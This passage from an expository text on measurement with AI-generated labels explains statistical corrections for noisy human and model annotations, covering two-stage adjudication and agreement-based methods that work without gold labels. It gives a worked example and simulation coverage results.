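Prediction-powered inference and the method of Candès and colleagues both treat the hand labels as correct. If people had overlooked a fifth of the personal attacks in the first example, the true share would be about 6.1%, outside the reported interval of 4.0% to 5.8%. For a dataset finished by the method of Candès and colleagues, the experts' error rate has to be added to the guaranteed limit, as in the section on injury records. Calderon and colleagues do not assume that any one person is right, but a model that makes the same mistakes as the group can pass their test.

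*From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) proposes treating each human label as a noisy measurement of an underlying true label. *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels* (Chew and Williams, 2026) uses a similar idea in a two-stage correction. A model labels everything, people label a random sample, and an adjudicator reviews a random part of that sample. The adjudicator's decisions correct the human labels, which then correct the model's.

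In the first example, the model found attacks in 5.7% of posts, and the human labels lowered this by 0.8 points. If the adjudicator found that the human labels were on average 0.5 points too low, the estimate would be

5.7% − 0.8% + 0.5% = 5.4%.

The full method also uses the human and machine labels to predict the adjudicator's decisions, which makes the estimate more precise. The adjudicator can review a larger share of disputed items than of others, as long as every item has some known chance of review and the researcher weights the results accordingly.

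Chew and Williams simulated 50,000 items, of which people labelled about a tenth. They applied the usual correction, which treats the combined label of two human coders as the truth. None of the resulting 95% intervals for a regression coefficient contained the right value in any of three scenarios, each run 1,000 times. For the share of positive items, between 43% and 82% of the intervals contained the right value. With the two-stage correction, 94% to 96% of the intervals contained the right value for both quantities.

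Using only the adjudicated items was also valid but usually less precise. The two-stage method reduced the typical error by 10% to 17%, except in the hardest scenario, where the coders' labels added almost nothing. A test with about 116,000 Wikipedia comments and real crowdworkers gave similar results, although the labels treated as correct came from another group of crowdworkers. The method defines the correct label as whatever the adjudication procedure would produce, so a biased adjudicator would bias the result.

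In *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels*, Egami and Shin (2026) replace trusted human labels with three or more imperfect sets of labels, such as those from different families of language models. They estimate each set's error rates from the pattern of agreement among the sets, as the Hui-Walter method does for medical tests. Unlike Hui-Walter, their method allows for errors that models share, as long as measured features of the text, such as its length or style, account for them. With more than three sets of labels, researchers can partly test this assumption.

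The method would fail if several models misread a rule in the same way for reasons that the text's features did not capture. That is a serious risk, because the models in the experiments described in the Pinterest section often made the same mistakes. Egami and Shin cite an approach by Chen, Rambachan and Tamer that allows the models' errors to coincide in any way. This approach gives a range instead of a single estimate, and researchers have to supply limits on the models' accuracy from outside the data.
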